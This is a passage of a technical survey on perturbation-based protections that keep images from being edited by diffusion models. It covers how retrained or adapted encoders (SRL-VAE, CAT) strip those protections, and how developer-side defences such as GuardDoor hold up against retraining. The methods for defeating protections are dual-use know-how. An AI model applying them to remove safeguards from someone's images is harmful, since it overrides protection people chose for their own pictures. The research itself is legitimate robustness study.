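Some editors may not need a separate purifier to edit protected pictures. Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to protect pictures, then gave them to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Seedream, Qwen-Image and Step1X-Edit. They report that all five edited the protected pictures about as well as clean ones. Their evidence is example pictures rather than scores, but it suggests that perturbations made on an old open model offer little protection against commercial editors.

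Protectors can include a purifier in the attack, as AntiPure does with limited success, but they then need to guess which purifier the editor will use.

### Encoders that resist perturbations

An editor who runs an open model can replace its encoder instead of cleaning every picture. The encoder has only a few percent of Stable Diffusion's parameters, so retraining it takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. The new encoder must still give ordinary pictures nearly the same latent codes as the original did, or the existing denoiser and decoder will not work properly.

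Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, do this with adversarial training. Their method, SRL-VAE, first uses PGD to find a perturbation that makes the autoencoder reconstruct a picture badly. It then updates the encoder to reconstruct the original despite the perturbation, and repeats both steps on new pictures. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the frozen decoder, the encoder's loss is

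$$\|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda L_{\mathrm{LPIPS}} + \alpha\left(\|\mu-\mu_0\|_2^2 + \|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_0^2\|_2^2\right)$$

$L_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}$ penalizes perceptual differences between the reconstruction and the clean picture. The last term keeps the mean and log-variance for clean pictures close to the original encoder's values, $\mu_0$ and $\log\sigma_0^2$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the new encoder more compatible with the old model but makes it less robust.

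Lee and colleagues trained the encoder for 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They then edited 100 protected pictures and compared the results with edits of the clean ones. A lower FID means that less of the protection remains:

| Encoder | PhotoGuard | Mist | Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 221.1 | 146.1 | 86.4 |
| SRL-VAE | 68.4 | 60.5 | 57.3 |

The new encoder did little harm to ordinary pictures. On photographs from MS-COCO, the reconstruction PSNR rose from 23.68 to 24.46, while LPIPS worsened slightly from 0.14 to 0.15. An editor can therefore use it on every picture without checking for a perturbation.

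These results concern attacks that move the latent code's position. SRL-VAE's training penalizes any perturbation that spoils the reconstruction, so it may also help against attacks on the variance, but Lee and colleagues don't test these. A protector with access to the new encoder could also attack it directly, which would be a harder test than reusing existing protections.

Simpler retraining also works to some extent. Zhao and colleagues trained an encoder to give noisy pictures the same latent codes as clean ones, using only random noise. It raised the PSNR for PhotoGuard-protected pictures from 14.66 to 16.88, compared with 17.55 for clean pictures processed the same way. It also removed nearly all the protection provided by DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, whose perturbations reach the denoiser only through the encoder.

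Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, leave the original autoencoder's weights unchanged and add small trainable adapters to it. They train these on the protected pictures themselves:

$$\min \; \|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)) - (x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

This loss doesn't require the clean original, because the protected picture looks almost the same and a code that reconstructs it accurately should represent the right content. In tests of nine protections on faces, the adapters moved the latent codes back toward those of the clean pictures. Peng and colleagues report that this made the protections much less effective against personalization.

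They also tested whether the denoiser has trouble learning from distorted codes. They fine-tuned a model on a single protected picture until it had memorized the picture, and it reproduced the distorted code about as accurately as a clean one. The damage therefore seems to come from the code rather than from difficulty in learning it. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' test on perturbed latent codes, but both tests used very few pictures.

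### Models that respond to protected pictures

Developers can also change the encoder to help protectors. *GuardDoor* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the autoencoder so that it maps protected pictures to a fixed pattern. The model still returns an edit, but the edit is useless because it isn't faithful to the original picture. The perturbation acts as a marker that the model has been trained to recognize, so it doesn't have to exploit an accidental weakness.

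Protection built into a model is hard to maintain when the developer releases the weights, because users can retrain the model. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) proposes four requirements. The model should disrupt misuse of protected images, work normally on other images, support existing protection tools and keep its protection when someone modifies the weights.

Their experiments focus on the last requirement. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder to respond to Mist perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the usual 16/255, and simulated a user who retrains the encoder to reconstruct protected pictures normally. Their method resists this by simulating such retraining during the model's own training and rewarding protection that survives it. One version simulates only a few updates, while the other also accounts for how far a much longer attack would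 move the weights.

The table gives the LPIPS between edits of protected and clean pictures, and a higher LPIPS means stronger protection. Fidelity is the PSNR between the modified and original autoencoders' reconstructions of clean pictures.

| Autoencoder | Protection at release | After 20 epochs of retraining | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | – | – |
| Trained to respond to Mist | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
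| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The developer's help made a faint perturbation highly effective, but without long simulated attacks, one epoch of retraining removed the protection. The retrained encoder even resisted Mist better than the original. Long simulated attacks preserved most of the protection but made reconstructions worse for everyone who uses the model.

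A user can still easily avoid the protection by restoring the original autoencoder if it is available, so Kang and colleagues assume that the developer releases only the protected version. That assumption doesn't hold for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they use only as a test case. A second training run retained a score of 0.495 instead of 0.622. The simulated user retrained only the encoder and didn't tune the attack to this defence. They describe the result as a delay on a single consumer graphics card, not as security.
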